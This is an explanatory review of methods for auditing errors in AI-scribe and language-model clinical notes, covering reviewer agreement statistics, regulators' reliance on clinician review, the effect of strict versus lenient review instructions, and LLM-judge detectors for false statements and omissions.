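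Some definitions of safety ignore how harmful an error is. In a randomised trial at a university hospital, registered as *the accuracy and efficacy of large language model written hospital course summaries*, a summary is safe if it includes all the important information and nothing in it is incorrect or hallucinated. A committee that doesn't know how each summary was produced decides whether it is safe. Taken literally, this definition would fail all three drafts, including A because of the hay fever tablets. The definition works for comparing summaries drafted by a model with summaries written by doctors, as long as nobody treats the failure rate as the rate of dangerous summaries.

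### Whether clinicians catch the errors

Severity grades describe what could happen if nobody corrected the error, but the usual plan is for a clinician to correct it. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on training doctors to use AI scribes, points out that this plan assumes the reviewer is competent to find the errors and the review actually takes place. It argues that the published evidence supports neither assumption, because most studies of scribes in use have measured documentation time and staff burden.

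In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) tested a small model based on Meta's Llama 3 in a simulation at a hospital in Seoul. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes by hand for 50 past cases. After an hour's break, they edited the model's drafts for the same cases in a different order.

The team audited the 50 drafts and found six omissions and one confabulation, their term for a fabrication. The confabulation described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it from their edited notes, and the least experienced physician left it in.

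The five-out-of-six result covers only one error, and the conditions differed from ordinary work in ways that could have raised or lowered it. The physicians had recently written up the same case by hand, which should have made an invented procedure easier to notice. But they were working from records of past visits, and a doctor who had actually treated the patient would probably remember whether there was a splint.

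Song and colleagues checked whether the notes physicians had written by hand included the items the model omitted. Of the 36 relevant notes (six cases with six physicians each), 21 left out the same item as the model. The team takes this as a sign that the missing items were unimportant.

That is plausible, but the physicians may also have forgotten things that matter, since the median handwritten note took 69.5 seconds. The other 15 notes included the item, so a physician thought it worth the time in those cases. Asking a clinician to grade the six omissions for harm would have been a more direct test. The team checked whether the physicians had removed the confabulation from the edited notes, but not whether they had restored the missing items.

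Editing made the notes shorter and, if anything, slightly less correct and complete. Three other emergency physicians, who didn't know which notes had been edited, gave the unedited drafts an average of 4.45 out of 5 for correctness and 4.34 for completeness, compared with 4.38 and 4.23 for the edited notes. The differences are small, and they were no longer significant when the team counted only the first time each rater saw a case. Still, a clinician who edits a draft can remove correct information along with the mistakes.

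It is unclear whether omissions are harder to catch than false statements. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and other healthcare, suggests that they may be, since the reader has to recognise that something is absent. In a study separate from their audit of two scribes, Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians in that study caught omissions at about the same rate as objective errors. However, a reply to a message is short and the physician can compare it with the patient's question, so this finding may not apply to notes on half-hour consultations.

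The most favourable figure in *For the record* is for notes made with speech recognition, where human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians may catch a language model's mistakes less often. Speech recognition often turns a misheard word into obvious nonsense, such as the "high flow nephrosis" in ACI-Bench, but a language model's mistakes usually come in fluent sentences that make medical sense.

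Review also takes time that a busy clinic may not have. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. The physicians in Seoul took a median of 32 seconds to finish a note with the model's help. Their notes were much simpler, but half a minute leaves little time to check a draft against the record.

In everyday use, hospitals can measure how much clinicians edit drafts but not how carefully they read them. At Davis, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. A physician may have signed a draft unedited because it needed no changes or because they didn't read it. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the shares of unedited and heavily edited notes over time, because a rise in unedited notes could mean that physicians have become less vigilant. It could also mean that the software has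 improved, so someone would need to audit a sample of the unedited notes to find out.

Suppose that the audited notes at Davis, 5.3% of which had an error graded 4 or 5, were typical of all 7,545 drafts. About 400 drafts would then have had such an error. If physicians corrected five out of six, as they did with the splint, about 67 would have entered the record uncorrected. If they corrected only half, about 200 would have. The software's safety therefore depends heavily on the share of serious errors that physicians correct, which hardly anyone has measured in practice.

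### How far regulators rely on clinician review

Regulators have to decide whether an AI scribe is a medical device, and the clinician's role affects that decision more in some countries than in others.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law excludes some health software from the definition of a device. Software for electronic patient records qualifies only if, among other conditions, health professionals or people they supervise created, stored, transferred or reviewed the records, and the software isn't intended to interpret them for diagnosis or treatment. Software that makes recommendations to professionals can also qualify if they can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it. The law gives weight to the opportunity for review but sets no standard for how many errors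 the reviewer has to catch.

Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) instead classifies digital scribes by what the software does, according to its 2025 guidance. A scribe that only records and transcribes a conversation isn't a medical device, but one that analyses the conversation and suggests a diagnosis or treatment the clinician hadn't mentioned is. On a literal reading, a scribe that wrote "peptic ulcer disease" when the doctor had only ordered tests could count as a medical device, even if an auditor accepted the diagnosis as a reasonable inference.

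NHS England's April 2025 guidance on ambient scribes treated products that use generative AI to summarise consultations as likely medical devices. They would need at least Class I status, the lowest, with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Manufacturers generally declare their own compliance for this class. Under the guidance, clinicians were expected to check the output, but the organisation adopting the product also had duties. The NHS safety standard DCB0160 requires it to have a clinical safety officer, a safety case and a hazard log with the estimated severity and likelihood of each hazard. A local audit can supply both estimates, and the estimated likelihood of harm will be more realistic if the audit compares the signed notes with the drafts to see which errors clinicians left in.

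## Human reviewers and the standard they apply

In some audits, the reviewer is the clinician who signs the draft. This is inexpensive, and the clinician may remember details of the visit that no recording contains. Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, used this design at a medical group in Hawaii, where 79 clinicians produced more than 25,000 notes with the scribe Abridge in three months. The clinicians rated 494 notes from 1 to 5, giving 86.6% a 4 or 5 for accuracy and 82.5% a 4 or 5 for thoroughness.

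A clinician who overlooks an error will rate the note as accurate, so the audit misses the same errors that the signer let into the record. The physicians at Davis also rated their own notes, and according to Fox and colleagues, the Davis paper describes its result as a likely undercount. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a 2026 survey of British GPs, warns against treating such judgements as objective evidence. Its respondents thought that scribes had improved their notes, but they also corrected those notes frequently.

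Hospitals depend on the same kind of review in everyday use, and so do some regulators. Unlike the 2025 NHS guidance, MHRA guidance from July 2026 (cited by Fox and colleagues) doesn't count a scribe that summarises consultations as a medical device if a clinician reviews the summaries.

### Reviewers who didn't write the note

Asgari and colleagues had two doctors review each note independently and a senior clinician settle their disagreements. The second doctor can catch errors the first missed, but a senior clinician who sees only the disagreements can't catch errors that both missed. The senior clinician's personal threshold also applies to every disputed case.

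Reviewers' threshold for what counts as an error can differ from that of other clinicians. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022), evaluators found an average of more than one incorrect statement per note, as well as omissions, in notes written by clinicians. A lead clinician then rechecked two of those notes. She or he agreed with the evaluators about two incorrect statements in the first, although the paper suggests that one was just the writer's habit of calling vomit "bilious", and found nothing wrong in the second.

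In a blinded comparison, reviewers rate AI and human notes of the same visit without knowing which is which. NEJM Clinician describes one led by the Veterans Health Administration, in which 11 AI scribes and three clinicians wrote up each of five simulated visits and six blinded raters scored each note. Blinding protects against prejudice for or against AI, provided the reviewers can't recognise the AI's style, which can be hard to ensure. *Large Language Model–Assisted Discharge Instructions for Diabetic Kidney Disease* used four unblinded evaluators and acknowledges that the format of the AI-assisted documents could have identified them even to blinded evaluators.

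Readers can also learn about the reviewers from how they rate notes written by humans. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study by Palm and colleagues (2025), in which reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. Without the second figure, readers might assume that the reviewers would have found hallucinations in almost none of the physicians' notes.

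### Keeping the disagreement

These designs usually produce one label for each suspected error, often by majority vote. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), three physicians independently marked a model's answers to 79 questions about patient records, and they agreed only moderately. An automated judge matched their majority vote on 96.2% of the answers. A two-to-one split and a unanimous decision produce the same label, so the 96.2% figure doesn't show how often the physicians disagreed.

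Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, kept the separate judgements instead. They studied chatbots' answers to medical questions, not clinical notes, but the method would work for either:

1. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers read each answer section by section and marked factual errors.
2. GPT-5 searched the same sections for errors.
3. The team collected 834 sections, nearly all of them because the readers disagreed with each other or with GPT-5.
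4. Medical experts judged these sections, and so did professional fact-checkers, who had to find published evidence.

In about 70% of comparisons between a first reader and a medical expert, the expert found an error where the reader had found none. The reverse happened in about 3%. One careful reading therefore misses many errors, though these comparisons covered only sections already flagged as suspicious. GPT-5 also missed errors that people caught.

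This design has its own bias. The adjudicators gave a first verdict before reading the comments about the suspected error, then read the comments, after which the medical experts could revise their verdicts. Reviewers who see one suspicious passage after another may also come to expect errors. An audit that keeps every judgement has several error rates to report, which is more honest but less convenient for a hospital that wants a single figure.

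### Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two reviewers gave the same answer. It can be very misleading when errors are rare. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 sentences and each flags five as wrong, but they have only one of those sentences in common:

| | B flags it | B passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags it | 1 | 4 | 5 |
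| A passes it | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The two reviewers agreed on 92 of the 100 sentences, but 91 of those were sentences that neither had flagged. They agreed on only one of the nine sentences that at least one of them flagged.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two reviewers would reach by chance:

κ = (p − c) ÷ (1 − c)

Here p is the observed agreement, 0.92, and c is the chance agreement. If A flags a share a of the sentences and B flags a share b, then

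c = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

When both shares are 0.05, c is 0.0025 + 0.9025 = 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about 0.16, which is barely better than chance.

Some statisticians think kappa is too harsh on rare categories. Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different chance term,

c = 2m(1 − m),

where m is the average of a and b. This assumes that reviewers guess only on difficult items, so the chance term shrinks as errors become rarer. In the example c is 0.095, and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.095) ÷ 0.905, or about 0.91.

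The same table of two reviewers' labels gives a kappa of 0.16 and an AC1 of 0.91. Kappa is a better measure of whether the reviewers find the same errors, while AC1 is a better measure of whether they would give a randomly chosen sentence the same label. Readers can calculate both if the audit publishes the table.

High raw agreement can also accompany low chance-corrected agreement in real data, including when errors are very common. Pairs of first readers in the chatbot study agreed 85% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which behaves much like kappa here, was only 0.15. When two medical experts judged the same suspicious section, they agreed 81% of the time, but alpha was only 0.05 because they called nearly everything an error. AC1 for the experts' counts would be about 0.76.

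### How well clinicians agree

AC1 tends to be high when one answer dominates, so a low AC1 is a bad sign. Fox and colleagues report that in *Are automated documentation-error judges fit to measure ambient AI scribes?* (2026), Bergman and colleagues asked ten clinicians whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. The AC1 was 0.24. Because the chance term can't exceed 0.5, two of these clinicians agreed, on average, at most 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

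Clinicians can agree much more closely on some tasks. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two clinicians independently label 46 documents for a tool that highlights likely errors. They measured agreement with F1, which is twice the number of sentences both clinicians flagged, divided by their combined number of flags. F1 ignores sentences that neither flagged. For omissions, it was 0.85 on hospital summaries and 0.72 on ACI-Bench visits. Agreement was lower on individual hallucinated sentences, which were rare.

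Those two omission scores are closer than they look. A model used to label the full datasets labelled about 49% of source sentences as omissions in the hospital data and 11% in ACI-Bench. Two people flagging sentences at random at those rates would get F1 scores of about 0.49 and 0.11, so the clinicians' agreement exceeded chance by more on ACI-Bench.

Many audits offer little evidence on this point. Gupta and colleagues, for instance, measured agreement on only ten notes that two people had labelled.

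### The reliability of PDQI-9

Rating a whole note avoids arguments about individual errors, but the raters still have to agree on the score. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* describes PDQI-9 as valid and highly reliable, but its researchers dropped the "useful" item because they found "extremely relevant" too ambiguous to score. The definition of "thorough" has a similar problem because it requires a note to cover every issue of importance to the patient, and the rater has to decide what those are.

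Walker and colleagues found a correlation (r) of 0.07 between two sets of scores for emergency department notes, which is still the clearest evidence against the scale. At that level, one set of scores accounts for about half a percent of the variation in the other. According to Fox and colleagues, the scores depended more on the rater than on the note.

A low correlation can also arise when all the notes are of similar quality, because small differences in the raters' judgement then outweigh real differences in quality. A high correlation wouldn't guarantee agreement, since a rater who always scored five points lower than a colleague would still have a correlation of 1 with that colleague. But hospitals can use the scale to choose between scribes only if it can separate good notes from slightly worse ones, and on these notes it couldn't.

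Suki's *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal*, an undated white paper, reports similar trouble with AI notes. Raters used PDQI-9 on 84 pairs of notes by two language models and disagreed about accuracy and about what counts as a hallucination. Their agreement also varied with which model wrote the note. Suki sells a scribe that hospitals may judge by this scale, so it has an interest in the result. The paper also points out that the original validation in 2012 used nine inpatient notes from three charts, which matters regardless of Suki's interest.

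The number of points on a rating scale can also affect how much raters agree. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by Wang and colleagues in which agreement changed when the team converted five-point ratings to three-point ones.

### The same errors under a strict and a lenient instruction

Reviewers may disagree because they notice different things or because they differ on what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues isolated the second cause in an experiment that used language models instead of human reviewers. They kept the list of suspected errors fixed and changed only the reviewer's instructions.

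The researchers drew 115 whole notes from their census of 565, sampling each scribe and consultation source in proportion to its share of the census. These notes contained 1,295 candidates that had already passed an importance filter. In the census, two models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, had each checked every candidate against the full note and transcript, and a third, GPT-5.4, had resolved their disagreements.

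Under the census's instructions, the reviewer had to refute a candidate error if there was any defensible way to do so, for example because the note had used a paraphrase, a normal convention or a justified inference, or because the error was clinically immaterial. The reviewer also had to refute a candidate when in doubt.

For the experiment, Claude Opus 5 reviewed the 1,295 candidates again under a lenient instruction. This told it to act as an informal reviewer about to sign the note and to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if minor or arguable. The model, settings and evidence were the same. The software would have stopped the run if the two prompts had differed anywhere except in the instruction and its closing question.

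| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates verified | Notes with a verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 121 (9.3%) | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 230 (17.8%) | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 deciding splits | Strict | 134 (10.3%) | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 1,023 (79.0%) | 96.5% |

The instruction changed the share of verified candidates by 69.7 percentage points (95% interval 65.5 to 73.6). 902 candidates went from refuted to verified, and none went the other way. The lenient review also kept all 134 errors that the stricter full panel had verified.

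Adding a second model and a tiebreak barely changed the count, but under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 alone flagged twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 alone. The two models agreed on 86.2% of all candidates in the census, with a kappa of 0.44. Here too, raw agreement was high because both reviewers mostly gave the same answer, "refuted".

The lenient instruction both widened the definition of an error to include minor faults and removed the rule that doubt counts against a finding, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. The 1,295 candidates came from earlier searches by Claude Opus 5, so a reviewer reading the notes afresh might have produced a different list. Each lenient verdict came from a single call to one model.

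A language model may follow "refute it if at all defensible" more literally than a doctor would. Clinicians bring habits from their own practice, so a new instruction might change their judgments much less. No human reviewers applied the two instructions to the same candidates, so the 69.7 points can't be used as an estimate of the effect in audits by people.

*Quality, consistency, and clinical safety of AI-generated versus clinician-written clinical notes* (Bergman and colleagues, 2026), which Fox and colleagues also cite, compared a vendor's AI notes with clinicians' notes on 385 consultations across five countries. All the authors have ties to the vendor. A calibrated automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working without its help found errors in 6.2%. The clinicians may have missed real errors, or the software may have flagged things that don't matter.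 Asking a few more doctors might not settle the question, since agreement was low among the ten clinicians in the other Bergman study.

### Which errors survive a strict review

A strict standard doesn't shrink every category equally. These are some of the survival rates in the full census:

| Suspected error | Candidates | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measured value | 115 | 32.2% |
| Fabricated content | 395 | 24.6% |
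| Wrong person or source | 135 | 20.7% |
| Omission | 1,284 | 6.1% |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 5.2% |
| Plan or possibility written as done or definite | 552 | 4.5% |

Fox and colleagues explain the pattern by how easily a reviewer can check the claim. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, but an omission requires a judgement about what the note should have contained, and a reviewer looking for a defence can usually argue that the missing fact wasn't important enough. Among candidates that the panel itself rated as highly important, omissions survived at about the same rate (15.3%) as errors of any kind (15.7%).

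However, the pattern doesn't match the danger to the patient. The category with the lowest survival rate includes tests that the note lists as done when nobody has booked them.

The lenient review put the categories in roughly the same order but with much smaller gaps. The exception was text under the wrong heading, whose survival rate in the sample rose from 4.3% to 88.5%, presumably because a misplaced sentence is easy to excuse but also obviously worth moving. A hospital that used the strict standard might conclude that its scribe rarely puts text in the wrong place, even if clinicians were moving sentences every day.

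The standard even affected how the products compared. Under strict review, the share of candidates verified was 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best. Under lenient review, the ratio was 1.2, and the two worse scribes swapped ranks.

### Two clinicians check the panel

Fox and colleagues also asked two clinicians to judge some of the suspected errors the panel had reviewed, without knowing what the panel had decided. Each clinician saw the suspected error, the full note and the full transcript.

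| | Verified errors judged genuine | Refuted candidates judged genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Physician who co-wrote the study | 20 of 21 | 9 of 9 |
| Independent clinician | 12 of 12 | 4 of 4 |

The first column suggests that most of the published errors are real, though the 95% intervals are wide (77.3% to 99.2% for the physician and 75.8% to 100% for the independent clinician). The one rejected error concerned a patient's reason for stopping a medicine, in a passage where the recording was unclear.

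The second column suggests that the panel was stricter than either clinician. In one refuted case, the doctor had apparently been explaining a warning sign of meningitis, a rash that doesn't fade under pressure. The note implied that the patient had such a rash, but the patient's rash did fade. All 13 refuted candidates came from a group that the panel had refuted despite rating them highly important, so they aren't typical of the panel's refutations.

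Between them, the two clinicians judged 45 of 46 items genuine. The test included no errors invented by the team, so it can't show whether the clinicians were right every time or tend to accept whatever a checking system flags. Fox and colleagues gave them separate samples to get more of the findings checked, which is reasonable, but a few shared items would have given some measure of how often the clinicians agreed. The physician had designed the review process, a conflict of interest that the paper acknowledges.

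In an earlier session, the same physician was much less willing to accept suspected errors, and called none of the ten refuted omissions a real omission that the study should have counted. That session used different cases, and most items showed only part of the note. It also asked whether the study should have counted an omission, which is a higher bar than whether a documentation failure is genuine, so the wording may have influenced a human reviewer as well.

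### Choosing a standard for a purpose

Fox and colleagues conclude that neither standard is correct and that an error rate makes sense only alongside the method that produced it. In the dispute over reasonable inferences, Vachhani and colleagues argue instead that one standard is right. There is a good case for a version of their view in which the right standard depends on the audit's purpose.

A clinic that wants to know how much editing its doctors face should use something like the lenient standard. The resulting 96.5% is less surprising as the share of drafts that need at least one correction than as an error rate. The clinicians in Hawaii reported editing about 79% of their notes, and those at Davis changed about 85%, although some of those edits were surely matters of taste.

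A patient-safety team needs a rule based on an error's consequences. Fox and colleagues tested one in their companion paper, where reviewers flag a note only if it would give a clinician a different understanding of the patient's situation than the transcript supports. The strict standard's rule about doubt would be a mistake for this team, because someone should check the note if a reviewer can't tell whether it has the right allergy. A hospital that wants to hold a vendor to its contract has the opposite need, because it has to show errors that the vendor can't explain away.

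Some standards are better than others, but two reviewers can apply the same wording differently even when the purpose is stated. Given identical strict instructions, Claude Opus 5 flagged 27.8% of the notes and GPT-5.5 flagged 54.8%. An audit therefore needs a written rule, worked examples of borderline cases and a measure of agreement between reviewers.

Readers also need to know the rule for counting errors. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor that reported that its notes captured 90.2% of the relevant information. The vendor had counted only major or critical gaps as defects, which readers could not tell from the percentage alone.

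NHS England requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but Fox and colleagues point out that it doesn't provide a standard for measuring that rate. A supplier could truthfully report either 6.2% or 24.4% for the same notes, based on the figures from Bergman and colleagues. A hospital comparing two suppliers would do better to have its own reviewers apply one written standard to both, and to choose that standard before anyone knows which supplier scores better under it.

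## Detecting errors with language models

Careful checking by clinicians is slow. To test their automatic checker, VeriFact, Chung and colleagues had 25 clinicians label 13,290 statements from the hospital summaries of 100 patients, with each statement labeled by three clinicians. The labeling took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per label. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* calls expert review too slow and expensive for the routine checks these systems need, since a hospital would have to repeat it whenever a vendor changed the model or the prompt.

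LLM judges are much faster than physicians. *Artificial Authority*, a paper on LLM judges in healthcare, describes one that scored summaries on the adapted version of PDQI-9 in 22 seconds each, compared with about ten minutes for a physician. Its scores agreed closely with the physicians' (an intraclass correlation of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement), but such scores don't show which sentence is wrong or which fact is missing.

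### One prompt over the whole note

The simplest judge receives the transcript, the note and a question, such as whether the note is accurate and complete, and returns a verdict or a score. This can cost as little as half a cent per note.

*MEDEC* (2024) is a public test of whether models can spot false statements in clinical texts. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, describes it as a set of 3,848 texts covering errors in diagnosis, management, treatment, drug therapy and the organism causing an infection. The model has to decide whether a text contains an error, find the sentence containing it and correct it. Doctors outperformed the models of 2024. *MedErrBench* (2026) criticises MEDEC for covering only one language and too few types of error.

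Fox and colleagues ran a whole-note judge on 300 texts from MEDEC. At a setting where it wrongly flagged 10% of the correct texts, it caught 51.3% of the errors. MEDEC supplies no source record, so the judge had to notice that a statement made no medical sense. Auditing a scribe takes a different skill, because a scribe's errors can be medically plausible. If a patient takes 1,000 mg of paracetamol and the note lists 500 mg, the mistake can be found only by checking the transcript. MEDEC also contains no omissions, because all its errors are substitutions.

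### Checking each claim against the record

VeriFact gives the judge smaller tasks. It works in four steps:

1. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, splits the summary into separate claims.
2. It splits the notes in the patient's chart in the same way and stores the results in a searchable database.
3. For each claim, search software retrieves the most relevant chart facts, up to 50 in the best version.
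4. The model compares the claim with those facts and labels it supported, not supported or not addressed.

In one example, a summary stated that a patient was intubated because of worsening septic shock. VeriFact retrieved nursing notes that said he was intubated for a procedure, and marked the claim as not supported. A clinician skimming the summary could easily miss the error, because septic shock is a good reason to intubate someone.

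In the January 2025 preprint, VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' consensus on 92.7% of sentences from summaries written by a language model, and on 88.8% of single claims. Clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7% of sentences and at most 88.5% of single claims. Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician, but they compare its 92.7% for sentences with the clinicians' 88.5% for single claims.

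Even the comparison on sentences gives VeriFact an unfair advantage. A consensus is less erratic than any one person, so a clinician would probably also match it more often than they match a colleague. A fairer comparison would measure how often one clinician matches a consensus of the others. Because most of the statements were supported, high overall agreement could also hide many missed errors.

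VeriFact was poor at telling its two negative labels apart. It never used "not addressed" for a sentence from a model-written summary, although that is the label for a complete fabrication. An auditor who only wants to know whether a sentence needs checking can merge the two labels.

Splitting the text can also create errors. One summary reported that several tests, including an ultrasound of the heart, showed no sign of various conditions. The model turned this into a claim that the heart ultrasound had found no infection around the eye.

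The timing of the check also matters. Agreement on single claims was only 79.2%, even with the negative labels merged, for summaries written by clinicians, who knew things that weren't in the available notes. Chung and colleagues expect a similar drop if a clinician edits a model's draft and adds information from memory. The checker would then flag some of the clinician's corrections.

Ye and colleagues organise each patient's chart as a graph that links diagnoses, medicines, test results and dates. Their fine-tuned model found 90.9% of the contradictions in 1,103 sentences from 50 patients, and 76.5% of its contradiction flags were right. But the test errors were generated deliberately by software, so the model may do less well on natural ones. If errors were rarer in ordinary summaries, the share of correct flags would also fall, because there would be more correct sentences to flag by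 mistake. Detectors built for general text aren't a good alternative, because *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* found that they struggled with clinical text.

Some vendors run this kind of check before the clinician sees the note. In MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), Tortus AI, the company behind the Asgari audit, describes a system it calls the Shell. The Shell compares each chunk of a note with the transcript and anything the clinician typed in. It removes or rewrites unsupported content, then checks the rewrites. In the company's test on real consultations, the share of chunks with unsupported content that could influence clinical decisions fell from 2.9% to 1.3%.

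Tortus reported only precision, the share of chunks that the source supports, which reached 98.9%. The company had considered including omissions but narrowed its plan. The precision figure leaves 1.1% of chunks unsupported, yet 1.3% were supposedly both unsupported and able to influence decisions. The two measures may have used different checks.

Precision doesn't measure omissions. A note that said only "the patient has a cough" would score 100% if the patient had a cough. A system that deletes doubtful sentences can raise its precision even if some of those sentences were true, and the score wouldn't show the new omissions. VeriFact can't detect omissions either, as its paper acknowledges.

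Regulators have little experience with these judges. In an earlier round of the sandbox, Philips used one to assess artificial radiology reports. The MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) describes that judge as having "some limitations".

### Flawed notes and their clean twins

Fox and colleagues made 500 altered notes, each with one known error, which allow a direct comparison between the two kinds of error. A judge separately scores each altered note and the version without the error. The test measures how often the judge gives the altered note the lower score, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 0.5.

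The team tested eight versions of the whole-note judge on 495 of the pairs. Each version checked either for support alone or also for completeness, gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and answered either once or eight times. Results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for commission errors and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

| Judge | Commission errors | Omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
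|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes or no, asked once | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support and completeness, yes or no, asked eight times | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness, scored, asked eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| The judge the team uses in its own business | 0.89 | 0.52 | 16.4% | 12.1% |

The last two columns matter more to a hospital because it never has a clean version of the same note for comparison. None of these judges flagged notes with omissions much more often than clean ones. The second judge caught the most omissions, but it also flagged a third of the clean notes.

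The judges in the table were all GPT models from one family, run with no reasoning before the answer and a limit of 1,024 tokens. Fox and colleagues chose these settings to match what companies spend on evaluation, but the settings limit the judges' performance. A judge from the Gemini family did better on single notes, flagging about 20% of those with an omission and fewer than 4% of the clean ones. Its endpoint required reasoning to stay on, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the model itself. Scores were still higher for commission errors (at least 0.95) than for omissions (at most 0.68).

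*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) found a similar weakness in language models used to judge chatbots' medical answers. It measured how well the judges' scores separated answers that clinicians considered complete from incomplete ones, again on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The results ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, and a model with extra biomedical training did no better than a general one.

### Why omissions are harder, and what didn't help

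A model judge can compare a false statement in the text with the transcript, but Fox and colleagues think the question "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing to check, because omitted information isn't in the text.

In AbsenceBench, a 2025 benchmark by Fu and colleagues, models compared an original document with an edited copy. They were good at finding insertions but much worse at finding deletions. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the attention mechanism, which relates words to one another, because a gap contains no words to attend to. Marking each gap with a placeholder recovered much of the loss, but this isn't possible in an audit because the auditor would need to have found the omission already.

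If this explanation is right, asking the same question in a different way shouldn't help much. The team tried five changes:

- Asking about completeness as well as support raised the omission results by 0.04 to 0.08. It also produced many more false alarms.
- Asking for a score instead of yes or no gave a similar gain. The judge flagged fewer notes of both kinds.
- Asking eight times instead of once helped least.
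- Rewording the prompt had mixed results. The team's own judge had an instruction that omissions were not errors, and deleting it made no improvement. Telling the judge to report omissions raised its result to 0.56.
- Letting software rewrite the prompt didn't help either. An optimiser called GEPA learned from the judge's mistakes and kept the rewrites that scored better. Its most promising rewrite gained 5.2 percentage points on the 20 consultations used to select it, then did 2.3 points worse than the original on 47 new ones.

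A test on MEDEC suggests why adding completeness to the judge's prompt looks more useful than it is. The change raised the share of errors caught from 87.8% to 96.8%, although nothing was missing from any of the texts. It also raised the share of correct texts flagged from 52.8% to 72.9%. The judge was flagging more texts overall, but it was no better at distinguishing correct texts from those with errors.

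### Listing the facts first

The approach that worked was to list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one is in the note. This replaces a vague question about what is missing with a specific question about each fact. Auditors use a fact sheet in the same way, and MED-OMIT measured omissions this way in 2023.

On 131 omission pairs that the optimiser had never seen, the team compared several ways of using the list:

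| What the judge did | Omission result |
|---|---|
| Gave one score for the note | 0.57 |
| Gave one score, with the fact list in the prompt | 0.63 |
| Gave one score, with extensive reasoning | 0.67 |
| Gave one score, with the list and extensive reasoning | 0.70 |
| Gave a separate verdict on each fact | 0.79 |

Repeated runs of the first judge ranged from 0.51 to 0.60, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The list alone accounts for only about a third of the improvement from the first row to the last. A judge that has the list can still miss an item when it has to give a single overall score.

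Fox and colleagues built two detectors on this principle. The first is a pipeline:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. The average was about 39 per note.
2. A second call removes unsupported and duplicate facts, and grades the rest by severity.
3. The judge decides whether each fact is fully present, partly present or absent, and the pipeline takes a second look at those marked absent.
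4. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The last step strongly affects how many omissions are caught. With identical verdicts and the same false-alarm rate, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission, while flagging notes with a low share of facts present caught 7.6%. One missing fact out of 38 lowers that share by less than three points, and clean notes averaged 95.3% against 92.9% for notes with an omission.

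On the full set, the pipeline flagged 72 of the 293 notes that had an omission (24.6%) and 3 of the 112 clean notes (2.7%). It costs about 45 cents per note and identifies the missing fact, so a clinician can check a single item, such as whether the note records an allergy to clindamycin.

The second detector used a prompt from the optimiser that told the judge to list the facts and check them one by one. The original settings didn't let the judge do this, but with extensive reasoning allowed, the same prompt produced the better detector. The judge nearly always gave clean notes 10 out of 10, so the team flagged any lower score. This caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission, at a false-alarm rate of 6.2%.

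This detector costs about a tenth as much as the pipeline, but that price seems to cover a single call, and the 36.9% comes from a majority vote over three runs. The detector gives the clinician only a score and does not show what is missing.

The pipeline resembles the method used to build the benchmark and shares some of its models, so it may be especially good at finding the facts that the benchmark's makers chose to delete. The team has two good pieces of evidence against this. A cruder fact-listing method with different prompts and a different extraction model did about as well on the paired test. And when the pipeline and the best whole-note judge disagreed about ten notes, a physician who didn't know which system had given which answer agreed with the pipeline on all ten. However, the physician was a co-author, and ten notes is a small sample.

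Both detectors still miss most omissions. People may not do much better. Fox and colleagues report that physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages in a study by Biro and colleagues caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions. The comparison is rough because those physicians didn't have the source document.

An audit that uses the pipeline also needs a separate check for false statements, such as VeriFact. The pipeline measures the share of listed facts present in a note, and adding a fabrication doesn't remove any of them. This measure scored only 0.66 for commission errors, worse than all eight whole-note judges.

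### Restated facts and real notes

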